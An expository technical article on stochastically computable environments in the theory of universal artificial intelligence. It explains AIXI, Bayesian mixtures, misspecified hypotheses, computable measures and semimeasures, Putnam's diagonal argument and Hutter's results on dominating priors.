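# Stochastically computable environments: the worlds that AIXI and related theories assume, and the worlds they exclude

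## Agents, environments and why the true world must be among the hypotheses

A stochastically computable environment is a world that a computer program could produce, step by step, given an endless supply of fair coin flips. The notion belongs to the theory of universal artificial intelligence, which studies how an agent with unlimited computing power should learn and act in a world it does not know beforehand. The theory centres on AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. No computer can run AIXI, but Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, treat it as a definition of optimal behaviour when computing power is unlimited, much as statisticians treat the minimax principle.

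*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) assumes only that some computable probability distribution generates what the agent perceives. This assumption determines which worlds AIXI can learn to predict, and it excludes others, including worlds that contain a second AIXI. The theory needs some assumption about the world because of the way a Bayesian agent learns.

### The loop of actions and percepts

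The agent and environment take turns. In each step, the agent picks an action *a* from a finite set, and the environment returns a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a reward (a number, usually between 0 and 1). The actions and percepts so far make up the history. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from the history. The environment is the rule that gives the probability of each next percept given the history and the agent's latest action, written ν(*e* | history, *a*).

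Under this definition, the probability of the next percept can depend on the entire history of actions and percepts. For example, a door may open only if the agent pressed a certain button ten thousand steps earlier. Standard reinforcement learning usually works with Markov decision processes, in which the current state holds everything relevant to what comes next. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) treats these as a special case. The only restriction is that an action cannot change the probabilities of earlier percepts. Multiplying the conditional probabilities along a run gives ν(*e*₁…*e*ₙ | *a*₁…*a*ₙ), the probability of a series of percepts when the agent takes a given series of actions.

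The agent aims to collect as much total reward as it can up to some horizon, not just the next reward. In Hutter's example, the environment is a series of chess games, each step is a move, and the agent receives a reward only when it wins a game. An agent that looked only one step ahead would play terribly. If the agent knew ν, it could calculate the best policy by working backwards from the horizon, averaging over percepts with the probabilities that ν gives and taking the maximum over actions. This calculation is enormous but finite. The problem is hard in principle because the agent does not know ν, and for AIXI the candidates for ν are programs.

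### Programs and what they cannot settle

The standard definition of a program goes back to Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, and it scans one square at a time. A finite table determines what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next, based on the current state and the scanned symbol. Tape and time are unlimited, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains, limits on memory or time never make a function uncomputable. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that for any computable problem there is a Turing machine that computes it.

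Turing also showed how to encode each machine's table as a whole number, so that all the machines can be listed. A universal machine reads the number of any other machine and imitates it. Once a universal machine is fixed, a program is a string of bits for that machine to run.

No general method can answer some questions about programs. The best known is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program, whether it ever stops. Suppose a program H could do this without error. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when run on its own text, and does the opposite. D would then stop on its own text exactly if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. Running a program until it stops confirms that it stops, but no amount of waiting can confirm that it runs forever.

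The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million ones has a low K, while a string of a million coin flips almost certainly has a K close to a million. For an environment ν, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes its probability law. This can be small even when the data look chaotic. The tosses of a biased coin, for example, are hard to compress, but a short program can compute their probabilities. The choice of universal machine shifts K by at most a constant. K is uncomputable because, although a search can keep finding shorter programs, the halting problem means it cannot in general rule out that a short program still running will eventually produce the object.

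### Mixtures and AIXI

An agent that does not know its environment can hold many candidates at once. Let 𝓜 be a countable class of environments, meaning that one can arrange them in a list, and give each member ν a positive starting weight *w*(ν), with the weights adding up to 1. The restriction to a list has a reason: no one can give every member of an uncountable class a positive weight and keep the total finite. The agent's forecast is the weighted average of the candidates' forecasts, called a Bayesian mixture and written ξ. After each percept the agent multiplies every candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to this percept, then divides by the mixture's own probability for it. With *h* for the history,

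$$\xi(e\mid h,a)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w(\nu\mid h)\,\nu(e\mid h,a),\qquad w(\nu\mid hae)=w(\nu\mid h)\,\frac{\nu(e\mid h,a)}{\xi(e\mid h,a)}.$$

Candidates that assigned higher probability to what happened gain weight relative to those that assigned it lower probability. Veness and colleagues prove that the mixture also satisfies the definition of an environment, so an agent can plan with ξ exactly as it would with a known ν. The agent then needs no separate rule for exploration, because planning with ξ already leads it to try an unfamiliar action when what it would learn would raise its later rewards by enough.

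AIXI is the agent that plans in this way with the widest class that programs allow. Its 𝓜 includes every environment whose probabilities a program can compute, and each ν has the weight 2 to the power −K(ν), so that every extra bit of complexity halves the weight. At step *t*, with horizon *m*, AIXI takes the action

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,[r_t+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_1\ldots e_m\mid a_1\ldots a_m).$$

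The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the mixture's probability for a complete series of percepts. The past percepts are fixed at what the agent actually observed, so an environment that made them improbable contributes little. The bracket contains the rewards still to come in that series. The alternating sums and maxima carry out the backward calculation, averaging over what the environment may do and taking the best action wherever the agent has a choice. The mixture's weights add up to less than 1, but multiplying them all by a constant doesn't change the chosen action.

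### Three coins

The agent can apply the updating rule to any class 𝓜, whether or not it contains the true environment. An example without actions shows what goes wrong when it doesn't. An agent watches a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, but its only hypotheses are that this probability is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. It starts with a weight of one third on each, so it forecasts heads with probability 0.5. After one head the weights are 0.2, 0.33 and 0.47, and the forecast rises to about 0.55. If the true probability were one of the three, the weight on it would approach 1 over time, but here all three hypotheses are false.

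How fast a hypothesis loses ground to the truth depends on its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, the average amount per toss by which the logarithm of its probability for the outcome falls short of the true law's. For a hypothesis *q* and a true bias of 0.6 this is

$$D(q)=0.6\,\ln\frac{0.6}{q}+0.4\,\ln\frac{0.4}{1-q}.$$

The values are about 0.1920 for the coin of bias 0.3, 0.0201 for 0.5 and 0.0226 for 0.7. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, state the general result that with finitely many hypotheses, independent observations and a single closest hypothesis, the weight on the closest one tends to 1, whether or not it is true. Here the closest hypothesis is 0.5, so the agent comes to believe that the coin is fair. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* contains a counterpart of this result for much larger models.

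The agent settles on 0.5 slowly, because 0.5 fits the coin only slightly better than 0.7 does. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.5 over 0.7 by 5/7, and each tail multiplies them by 5/3, so the two hypotheses break even at 60.29 per cent heads. The real coin comes up heads slightly less often than that. After a thousand tosses there is still more than a 40 per cent chance that 0.7 is ahead, and after a hundred thousand the chance is about 3 per cent. By a million tosses the agent is almost certain that the coin is fair, although a plain tally would show close to 60 per cent heads. The added evidence has made it more confident in a false hypothesis, and its forecasts will stay wrong however many more tosses it sees.

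A Bayesian agent still has a weaker guarantee when none of its hypotheses is true. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest thinking of the hypotheses as experts whom the agent trusts to different degrees. If loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happens, the agent's total loss never exceeds that of any one expert by more than the logarithm of 1 over the expert's starting weight. Here that is ln 3, or about 1.1, over any number of tosses, so the agent does nearly as well as the best of its three coins. But the best coin's loss still exceeds that of the true probabilities by about 0.0201 per toss, and the total difference grows without limit as the tosses continue.

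The closest hypothesis gives the best average prediction in the class under logarithmic loss, as *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) explains, but an agent may need its beliefs for other purposes, and the closest hypothesis need not be best for those. Suppose someone offers the agent, before every toss, a ticket that costs 55 cents and pays a dollar on heads. The ticket is worth 60 cents on average. An agent convinced that the probability of heads is 0.5 refuses it every time, while an agent convinced of 0.7, which has the larger divergence, would buy it every time and profit on average. An agent can therefore have nearly the best forecasts available in the class and still make the wrong choice at every step.

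If we remove the middle hypothesis, leaving 0.3 and 0.7, and the real coin is fair, the agent's beliefs never settle. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.7 by 7/3 and each tail divides them by 7/3, so the logarithm of the odds follows a symmetric random walk, which returns to zero infinitely often and goes arbitrarily far in both directions. The agent therefore swings forever between near certainty of 0.7 and near certainty of 0.3. Demski and Garrabrant list endless oscillation, poorly calibrated probabilities and bad estimates of hidden quantities among the things that can happen when the truth is missing. They add that the optimality results they know of for AIXI's actions, as opposed to its predictions, all require the truth to be in the class.

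Giving the truth even a very small weight fixes the problem in the three-coin case. If we add the hypothesis 0.6 with a starting weight of one in a million, on average its weight equals that of 0.5 after about 630 tosses and exceeds it from then on. Statisticians and learning theorists use the term realizability for the condition that the agent's beliefs give positive weight to the world it is in. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth.

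### Choosing the class in advance

Adding 0.6 to the list was easy because we already knew the coin's bias, but the agent has to choose its hypothesis class before the first percept. For coins, a well-known solution is to spread belief continuously over all biases from 0 to 1. Starting from an even spread, an agent that has seen *y* heads in *n* tosses forecasts the next head with probability (*y* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This forecast approaches the true bias of any coin whose bias is constant, including 0.6 for the coin above. The same agent fails on a device that strictly alternates heads and tails, because it keeps forecasting heads with probability at or near 1/2 when every outcome is certain. Adding hypotheses about alternation would fix this, but the agent would still fail on a device that outputs the binary digits of π.

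Each such repair addresses a failure that someone has already thought of. A general agent needs a class of environments chosen beforehand. The class must be wide enough that one can presume it contains the true environment, yet small enough for every member to have a positive weight. Hutter, following the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's earlier theory of prediction, includes every environment that a program can produce. Programs can be listed, so each environment can have a positive weight. The class contains the alternating device, the digits of π and every coin whose bias a program can calculate. To presume that it also contains the agent's own world is to claim that a program with a supply of random bits could have produced that world.

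## What it means for a world to be stochastically computable

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, apply the Church–Turing thesis to physics. On a strong form of the thesis, a program could compute the universe. They allow that the universe may be only "stochastically computable", meaning that a program could compute it if given access to random noise. If this is right, they argue, the largest interesting class of environments is the class of computable ones, including those that involve chance. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, finds such a claim about nature hard to evaluate. Its meaning is easier to define, and there are two ways to do so.

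### A program with random bits, or a program for the probabilities

One definition uses a probabilistic Turing machine, which Freer, Roy and Tenenbaum (2012) describe in *Towards common-sense reasoning via conditional simulation* as an ordinary Turing machine with an extra read-only tape of independent random bits. To serve as a world, the machine must write its output in order and never revise it. It must also keep producing output forever with probability 1 ("almost surely").

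The other definition starts from the probabilities. Leaving actions aside, let μ(*x*) be the probability that the output begins with the string *x*. The law μ is computable if a single program, given any *x* and any desired precision, approximates μ(*x*) to that precision.

The two definitions describe the same worlds, as Sterkenburg explains for binary sequences. *An Application of Computable Distributions to the Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (2018) gives a more general version, due to Freer and Roy, for any space whose points a machine can approximate ever more closely.

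To compute μ(*x*) to within 0.001 for a string *x* of *n* symbols, we run the machine on every possible beginning of the random tape, trying longer beginnings and allowing more steps as we go. A beginning of *k* bits has probability 2 to the power −*k*. We add up the probabilities of the beginnings that have already led to *n* symbols of output, counting no tape twice. Since the machine almost surely never stops producing output, this total approaches 1 and eventually passes 0.999. The beginnings that led to *x* then have a combined probability less than 0.001 below μ(*x*). If the machine might stop producing output, the total might never pass 0.999, and we would not know when to end the search.

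Given the probabilities, a machine can generate the symbols by treating its random tape as the binary digits of a number *U* drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces, one for each possible first symbol, with lengths equal to the symbols' probabilities. It reads digits of *U* and computes the boundaries more and more precisely until it can tell which piece contains *U*. It then writes the corresponding symbol, divides that piece in the same way for the second symbol, and so on. The procedure gets stuck only if *U* lies exactly on a boundary, which has probability zero because there are only countably many boundaries.

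An environment must also respond to actions. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, picture a machine that receives the actions one at a time on its input tape. The agent waits for each percept before it supplies another action, so a percept cannot depend on later actions. For the probabilities, this chronological condition is

$$\sum_{e_n}\nu(e_1\ldots e_n\mid a_1\ldots a_n)=\nu(e_1\ldots e_{n-1}\mid a_1\ldots a_{n-1}).$$

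Summing over all possible last percepts gives the probability of the earlier percepts, which must not depend on the agent's last action *a*ₙ. A device whose first percept always equals the agent's second action violates this condition. A program could work out that percept from the complete list of actions, but no program could show it before the agent takes that action. An environment may still predict the agent's next action from the history, and the prediction may be accurate.

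When actions are included, the machine must, with probability 1, keep responding whatever the agent does, and the program for the probabilities also takes the actions as input. The argument that the definitions agree is otherwise the same.

### Making a bias of 1/3 from fair bits

The bits on the random tape are fair, but the environment's probabilities need not be halves, quarters or eighths. To produce a symbol that is 1 with probability 1/3, a program can read two bits. If they are 00, it writes 1. If they are 01 or 10, it writes 0. If they are 11, it writes nothing and reads two new bits. The probability of a 1 is

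$$\frac14+\frac14\cdot\frac14+\frac14\cdot\left(\frac14\right)^2+\cdots=\frac13.$$

This is rejection sampling, in which the program draws from a set of equally likely cases and draws again if it gets an unwanted one. In a larger example, Freer and colleagues draw a whole number from 1 to 180, keep it only if it is divisible by 2, 3 and 5, and otherwise draw again with fresh bits. The result is one of the six multiples of 30, each with probability 1/6.

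The program for the coin reads 8/3 bits per symbol on average, though if its tape contains only ones, it never writes anything. The chance that it has not written a symbol after ten pairs is 1 in 4¹⁰, about one in a million, so running it for ten pairs on all possible tapes gives the probability of a 1 to within a millionth.

Any program that writes a particular first symbol with probability 1/3 must write nothing on some tapes. If it wrote a first symbol on every tape, there would be some number *N* such that it never read more than *N* bits before doing so. Otherwise one could construct, bit by bit, a tape on which it read forever. The probability of each possible first symbol would then be a whole number divided by 2 to the power *N*, and 1/3 is not such a fraction. This is why the definition requires endless output almost surely and not on every tape.

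The method of dividing the interval also works here, and uses fewer bits. In binary, 1/3 is 0.010101…, so the program can compare the tape with these digits and stop at the first difference. It writes 1 if the tape's digit is smaller and 0 if it is larger. Each bit on the tape has an even chance of differing from the corresponding digit, so the program reads an average of two bits per symbol. The same program works for a bias of 1/π, or any other number whose digits a program can calculate.

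### The law and the sequence it produces

A fair coin follows a very simple law, which gives every string of *n* tosses probability 2 to the power −*n*. Yet almost every endless sequence of tosses is uncomputable, meaning that no program can print it without random bits. Programs can print only countably many sequences, because there are only countably many programs. The probability that the coin produces any particular one of these sequences is at most 2 to the power −*n* for every *n*, so it is zero. Since there are only countably many of them, the probability that it produces any of them at all is also zero.

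Stochastic computability is therefore a property of an environment's probabilities, and it does not require that a program could have predicted the actual outcomes. An agent that knows a coin is fair forecasts heads with probability 1/2 on each toss, and no better forecast exists.

In a deterministic environment, the law is computable exactly when the sequence it produces is computable. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) treats such an environment as a law that gives probability 1 to every beginning of that sequence.

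### What random bits add to a computer

If almost every sequence of coin flips is uncomputable, a computer with a coin may seem able to do things that an ordinary computer cannot. In *Computability by Probabilistic Machines*, de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues (1956) studied whether this is true for machines that list the members of a set, such as all pairs of a whole number *n* and the *n*th digit of π.

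They considered two definitions of what it means for a machine with random input to list a set *S*. Under the stricter definition, the machine has a positive probability of printing exactly the members of *S*, in any order. Under the looser one, *S* is the set of symbols that the machine eventually prints with probability above 1/2. They proved that both definitions give the same sets, and that if the random bits are fair, an ordinary machine without random input can also list each of these sets.

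For the looser condition, an ordinary machine can try all beginnings of the random tape, add up the probabilities of those that lead to a given symbol, and print the symbol once the total passes 1/2. If a random machine prints exactly *S* with a small positive probability, then this probability exceeds 1/2 after some finite beginning of the tape. An ordinary machine with that beginning built in can use the same method, because each member of *S* passes the threshold and no other symbol does.

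In the slides *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, Phillips objects that the theorem seems to be nonsense because fair coin flips almost surely give an uncomputable sequence. They do, but the theorem is about listing particular sets. A machine that copies out its random tape will almost surely print something uncomputable, but the probability that it prints any given uncomputable sequence, such as the answers to the halting problem, is zero.

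The theorem holds for any coin whose bias is a computable number, and de Leeuw and colleagues showed that it fails for every other bias. Suppose a coin lands heads with an uncomputable probability *p*. A machine can toss it until the first binary digit of *p* is nearly certain from the proportion of heads, then do the same for the second digit with half the chance of error, and so on. With high probability it gets every digit right, and so prints a particular sequence that no ordinary program can print. An example machine in the 1956 paper works similarly. At stage *s* it takes the proportion of ones among the first 100 to the power *s* input bits, and prints the *s*th binary digit of that proportion. Because tosses of a coin with an uncomputable bias provide information as well as noise, the definition of a stochastically computable environment specifies fair bits. Bits with any computable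 bias would give the same class of environments.

These results assume unlimited time. According to the paper, they give no information about how fast the two kinds of machine perform a finite task.

Programs without random bits can produce only environments in which the history and the latest action determine the next percept. Adding random bits lets programs produce every environment that has a computable law.

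### Chance and hidden seeds

AIXI's beliefs are often written as a sum over programs, where each program gives one definite percept in response to each action and has a weight of 2 to the power minus its length. Sunehag and Hutter argue that an agent with these beliefs acts exactly like one whose beliefs cover a much larger class of environments, including ones governed by chance. They acknowledge that the sum looks restrictive, which helps explain why AIXI has a reputation for assuming a deterministic world.

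A program's text can include the random bits it will use. Suppose that on some universal machine a certain ten-bit header means "copy out the rest of the tape". Every program with this header is deterministic, since the bits after the header, the seed, fix all of its output. Together, these programs start with a weight of 2 to the power −10. If the agent sees 101, it discards every seed that does not begin with 101. The remaining weight is split equally between seeds that continue with 0 and seeds that continue with 1, so the agent forecasts each with probability 1/2, as it would for a fair coin.

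Discarding seeds also has the same effect as Bayes' rule. For example, some programs use fair bits to simulate a coin that lands on 1 with probability 1/3. When the agent sees a 1, it discards two thirds of the weight on these programs' tapes, leaving one third. If the agent treated the coin as a single hypothesis instead, Bayes' rule would also multiply its weight by 1/3.

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, prove the general result for sequences without actions. Let *U* now stand for a universal machine. Each program for *U* consists of a header I(*i*), which identifies one machine *T*ᵢ in a list of all machines, followed by the input for *T*ᵢ. Write λᵢ(*x*) for the probability that *T*ᵢ produces output beginning with *x* when its input is random, and ℓ for length in bits. Grouping the programs by their headers gives

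$$\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}=\sum_i 2^{-\ell(I(i))}\,\lambda_i(x).$$

The sum on the left is over deterministic programs, excluding any that extend a program already in the sum. The sum on the right is a Bayesian mixture of probability laws, each with a positive weight. The list of machines includes some that may stop producing output, so the mixture includes slightly more than the stochastically computable worlds.

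If one fixes the universal machine and chooses the weights for the laws separately, for instance as 2^(−K(ν)), the two sums agree only up to a constant factor in each direction. Researchers had known this for decades. Wood and colleagues then showed that, for any mixture whose weights a program can approach from below, some universal machine makes the agreement exact, except on the empty string. The constant factor matters little for prediction, because it changes the total logarithmic loss by at most a fixed amount, however long the sequence.

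*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) illustrates how deterministic hypotheses can yield probabilistic predictions with the example of a cat behind one of two doors. An agent can assign a probability of 0.6 to the cat being behind the first door even though each of its hypotheses places the cat definitely behind one door. More generally, *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) describes probabilistic laws as lying in the convex hull of deterministic ones, meaning that each probabilistic law is a weighted average of deterministic laws.

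For a coin tossed forever, though, the average has to run over infinite tapes, and there are too many of these to list, so the agent puts its weights on their finite beginnings. It could not instead use a list of complete computable sequences, each with a positive weight. A real coin almost surely produces a sequence that is not on the list, so every listed sequence would eventually differ from the tosses, and the mixture would not match the coin's law to within any constant factor.

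The same reasoning covers environments that respond to actions. A program can flip a coin whenever it needs a random bit, or read the bits from an infinite tape, hidden from the agent, that was filled with coin flips before the first step. The agent receives percepts with the same probabilities either way, so it cannot determine by experiment which method the program uses.

The agent can learn to predict random-looking bits if they come from a short seed. Suppose a deterministic generator produces such bits from a 100-bit seed, and describing the generator takes 200 bits more than describing a fair coin. The generator with the correct seed then starts with 2 to the power −300 times the coin's weight. Each new bit halves the coin's weight relative to the generator's, because the generator gave the bit probability 1 and the coin gave it 1/2. The weights are equal after 300 bits. After 320,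 the generator's weight is about a million times the coin's, and the agent predicts the bits almost perfectly. An agent with limited computing power might never find the seed.

### Worlds that the definition admits

The definition does not require several conditions that are common in statistics and reinforcement learning. In his 2007 paper on prediction, Hutter does not assume independence, the Markov property or stationarity. Lattimore and Hutter, whose agents act as well as predict, assume only that the environment is computable.

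Stationarity means that the probabilities of patterns stay the same over time. A program can violate it by using a counter to switch a coin's bias from 0.6 to 0.2 after a million tosses. A program can also violate the Markov property, on which Markov decision processes rely, for example by repeating at each step 2*t* the percept it gave at step *t*. The amount of the past that matters then grows forever, so any adequate state must grow too.

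In reinforcement learning, an environment is usually called ergodic if, roughly, the agent can always get back to where it was, so no mistake is permanent. A stochastically computable environment can contain traps, so it need not be ergodic. For example, one wrong action at the first step might lead to a reward of zero at every later step, whatever the agent does.

There is also no limit on running time or memory. Each step of the interaction lasts until the environment delivers a percept, however much computation that takes. The number of operations needed for the *t*th percept could double with each step, or grow far faster. An environment might contain an opponent that plays perfect chess by searching every possible game before each move. The environment may also read any number of random bits.

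The program can be long. A world whose laws fill a table with a trillion arbitrary entries is still stochastically computable, although AIXI would initially give it an extremely small weight.

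## Why the class is widened to semicomputable semimeasures

If a world is stochastically computable, its law is a computable measure. A measure assigns probabilities to finite strings so that the probabilities of a string's one-symbol extensions add up to that of the string. AIXI's hypothesis class contains the computable measures and also the laws of programs that may stop producing output. The set of computable measures is countable, so a weighted average over it exists, but AIXI uses the larger class because no program can list all the computable measures without also listing something else. The argument is easiest to follow for sequences of bits, without actions.

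### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 Hilary Putnam attacked Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define how strongly evidence supports a prediction. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), Sterkenburg explains that Putnam saw such a definition as the design for a universal learning machine, and set two conditions for it. The machine must eventually detect any computable pattern, so that the probability it assigns to the correct next symbol rises above 1/2 and stays there. It must also be computable, because otherwise it would not be an explicit method. Putnam proved that no machine can meet both conditions.

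The proof resembles the one for the halting problem. Take any computable predictor *p*, and write *p*(1 | *x*) for the probability that it gives to a 1 after the string *x*. Then build a sequence *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃… by the rule

$$z_t=\begin{cases}0&\text{if }p(1\mid z_1\ldots z_{t-1})>\tfrac12,\\1&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The predictor gives every bit of this sequence a probability of 1/2 or less, so it never detects the pattern. Yet the sequence is computable, since a program can print it by running the predictor on the bits so far and applying the rule.

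For the earlier coin-forecasting rule, (*y* + 1)/(*n* + 2), with 1 standing for heads, the construction produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which is the alternating device that defeats this rule. We could repair the predictor by giving half its weight to the hypothesis of alternation. But the repaired predictor is still computable, so the construction defeats it too, this time with 0, 1, then 1, 0 repeating forever.

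A program that computes probabilities only to a chosen precision cannot always tell whether a value is above 1/2 or exactly 1/2. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) therefore allows for a small error. If the program computes each of the predictor's forecasts to within 0.1, it can always choose a next bit whose probability is at most 0.6. The predictor then gives the first *n* bits a probability of at most 0.6 to the power *n*, which is less than 10⁻²² after a hundred bits.

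The law that gives this sequence probability 1 is computable. A mixture with a positive weight *w* on that law would give the first *n* bits a probability of at least *w* for every *n*. One law dominates another if it gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the other gives it, so the mixture would dominate this law. Putnam's construction shows that no computable predictor dominates every computable measure.

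It follows that no program can list all the computable measures and nothing else. If one could, we could average the measures on its list with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A program could compute this average to within a millionth using only the first 21 measures, because the rest have a combined weight of less than half a millionth. The average would be a computable predictor that dominates every computable measure, which is impossible.

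A program can list all programs, but it cannot filter out exactly those whose output may end. Consider a program that runs another program *q* and, if *q* stops, prints ones forever. Its output distribution is a measure only if *q* stops, so a perfect filter would solve the halting problem. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives this as the reason the theory has to admit programs whose output may end.

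Carnap replied to Putnam that he wanted to consider only laws under which a symbol depends on a fixed number of the symbols just before it. He thought no physicist would take seriously a law like Putnam's example, which makes the objects at prime-numbered positions red. A theory meant to cover every computable world cannot use this reply.

Putnam also believed that a different method could satisfy both conditions. This method keeps a list of hypotheses as people propose them and always predicts with the earliest one that fits the data. Sterkenburg points out that it succeeds only if someone eventually proposes the true hypothesis. Any procedure that proposed every computable hypothesis, and no others, would itself be uncomputable, so the method has the same problem as Carnap's.

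### Levin's list and the programs that fall silent

Around 1970 Leonid Levin found a larger class that a program can list. The idea is easier to see with functions of whole numbers. Suppose a program could list all computable functions *f*₁, *f*₂, … that return a value for every input. Then *g*(*n*) = *f*ₙ(*n*) + 1 would also be such a function, but it would differ from each *f*ₙ at input *n*, so it could not be on the list. The contradiction disappears if the list contains all programs, including those that never finish on some inputs. The program for *g* is then on the list, say at position *k*, and *f*ₖ(*k*) has no value.

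Levin's list contains every program that reads a random tape and writes its output in order, including programs that may fall silent. Let λᵢ(*x*) be the probability that the output of program *i* begins with *x*. If the program may stop after printing *x*, then some of the probability of *x* does not pass to either extension:

$$\lambda_i(x)\ \ge\ \lambda_i(x0)+\lambda_i(x1).$$

A semimeasure is a function that satisfies this condition and gives the empty string a probability of at most 1. Every measure is a semimeasure in which no probability is lost.

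A simple example is a program that reads its tape one bit at a time, printing 1 whenever it reads 1 and stopping for good when it first reads 0. Its output begins with *n* ones with probability 2 to the power −*n*, and it never prints a 0. After any number of ones, the next symbol is 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 0, so half of the remaining probability is lost at each step. The probability that the output consists of exactly *n* ones is 2 to the power −(*n* + 1). These probabilities add up to 1, so the program almost surely stops eventually.

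The loss can also happen all at once. In an example by Wyeth and Hutter, the empty string has probability 1 and every other string of length *n* has probability 2 to the power −(*n* + 1), so half of the probability is lost before the first symbol and none afterwards. A program can produce this semimeasure by reading one bit, stopping if it is 0, and otherwise copying out the rest of the tape.

For these two programs the missing probability is easy to calculate, but in general it is uncomputable. As before, we can add up the probabilities of the tape beginnings that have led to *x*, and the total rises towards λᵢ(*x*). But since the program may stop producing output, we never know how close the total is. A function is lower semicomputable if a program can approach it from below in this way. The programs on Levin's list produce exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures.

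The universal mixture is the weighted average of all of them:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_i 2^{-K(i)}\,\lambda_i(x).$$

Here *K*(*i*) is the complexity of the program's number in the list. Many programs produce the same semimeasure, so it appears in the list many times, but the repeats don't affect the argument. A search for shorter descriptions of *i* approaches the weight 2 to the power −*K*(*i*) from below, and running the programs approaches each λᵢ(*x*) from below, so the whole sum is lower semicomputable. The mixture therefore belongs to the class it averages. It dominates every member of that class, including all the computable measures.

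Putnam's construction still defines a sequence that defeats ξ, but no program can print it, because printing it requires confirming when the forecast for 1 is not above 1/2, which no program can do.

AIXI's class is the same, except that the programs also receive actions. The chronological condition now allows the sum over all possible last percepts to be less than the probability of the earlier percepts.

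### Which classes have a dominating element

Any countable class of laws has a mixture that dominates all of them, but it is harder to find one that a program can at least approximate. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, worked out when this is possible for classes at several levels of computability.

The weakest level is limit-computability. A number is limit-computable if a program's guesses converge to it, even if they move up and down with no known bound on the error. Hutter also separates laws whose probabilities are fractions that a program can compute exactly from laws whose probabilities it can compute to any precision, but the answers are the same for both.

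Every lower semicomputable measure is computable, so there is no separate class for lower semicomputable measures. The probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to 1, so as the lower bounds on all but one of them rise, the upper bound on the remaining one falls. This leaves four classes of semimeasures and three of measures, or 49 pairs. The table below combines pairs with the same answer.

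| Is there a dominating law that is… | for all computable measures? | for all lower semicomputable semimeasures? | for all limit-computable measures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a computable measure or semimeasure | no | no | no |
| a lower semicomputable semimeasure | yes | yes | no |
| a limit-computable measure or semimeasure | yes | yes | no |

Four results are enough to fill in all 49 entries.

Levin's mixture provides the first: some lower semicomputable semimeasure dominates all the others.

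The second is due to Solomonoff. Levin's mixture becomes a proper measure if we divide its forecasts for 0 and 1 by their sum. This never lowers the probability of a string, so the new measure dominates everything the old mixture did. Each forecast is now a ratio of two quantities that a program can approach from below, so it is limit-computable.

Third, no computable semimeasure dominates all computable measures. Putnam's argument shows this for sequences, and Hutter proves it for laws that pick a single whole number. He divides the numbers into blocks, with 2 to the power *n* − 1 numbers in the *n*th block. Given a law *P* whose values a program can compute exactly, he defines a new law *Q* that gives probability 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)) to the number in the *n*th block that is least probable under *P*. These probabilities add up to 1. In the 21st block, which has 1,048,576 numbers, *P* gives the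 chosen number a probability of less than a millionth, while *Q* gives it 1/462, over two thousand times as much. This ratio grows without limit as *n* increases, so *P* does not dominate *Q*. A short extra step extends the proof to laws that a program can only approximate.

The fourth result is that no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable measures. Hutter proves it by imagining a computer with a halting oracle, a device that determines whether any given ordinary program stops. The functions that such a computer can calculate to any precision are exactly the limit-computable ones. An ordinary program can imitate the oracle in the limit by guessing that each program runs forever and changing its guess if the program stops. The third result also holds for computers with a halting oracle, and this gives the fourth.

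The lower semicomputable semimeasures are special because, according to these results, they are the largest of Hutter's seven classes for which a limit-computable dominating law exists. Hutter adds that prediction requires the mixture to be computable in at least some weak sense, but doesn't require it to belong to the class it mixes over.

The choice is still not unique, and there is no largest class with a limit-computable dominating law. By the fourth result, for any limit-computable ρ there is a limit-computable measure μ that ρ does not dominate. The average (ρ + μ)/2 is also limit-computable, and it dominates both μ and everything that ρ dominates.

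Jürgen Schmidhuber found a naturally defined class larger than Levin's, the cumulatively enumerable semimeasures. Roughly, if the strings are in alphabetical order, a program can approach the running totals of their probabilities from below, though not necessarily each separate probability. The mixture over this class also belongs to it, so Levin's class isn't the only one closed under mixing.

### Normalised and conditional predictions

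Solomonoff's way of restoring the missing probability is called normalisation. It starts with probability 1 for the empty string and then sets

$$\xi_{\text{norm}}(x1)=\xi_{\text{norm}}(x)\,\frac{\xi(x1)}{\xi(x0)+\xi(x1)},$$

with the corresponding rule for 0. Applied to the program that stops on reading 0, this gives a law that prints ones forever with certainty. Applied to the example that loses half its probability at the start, it gives a fair coin.

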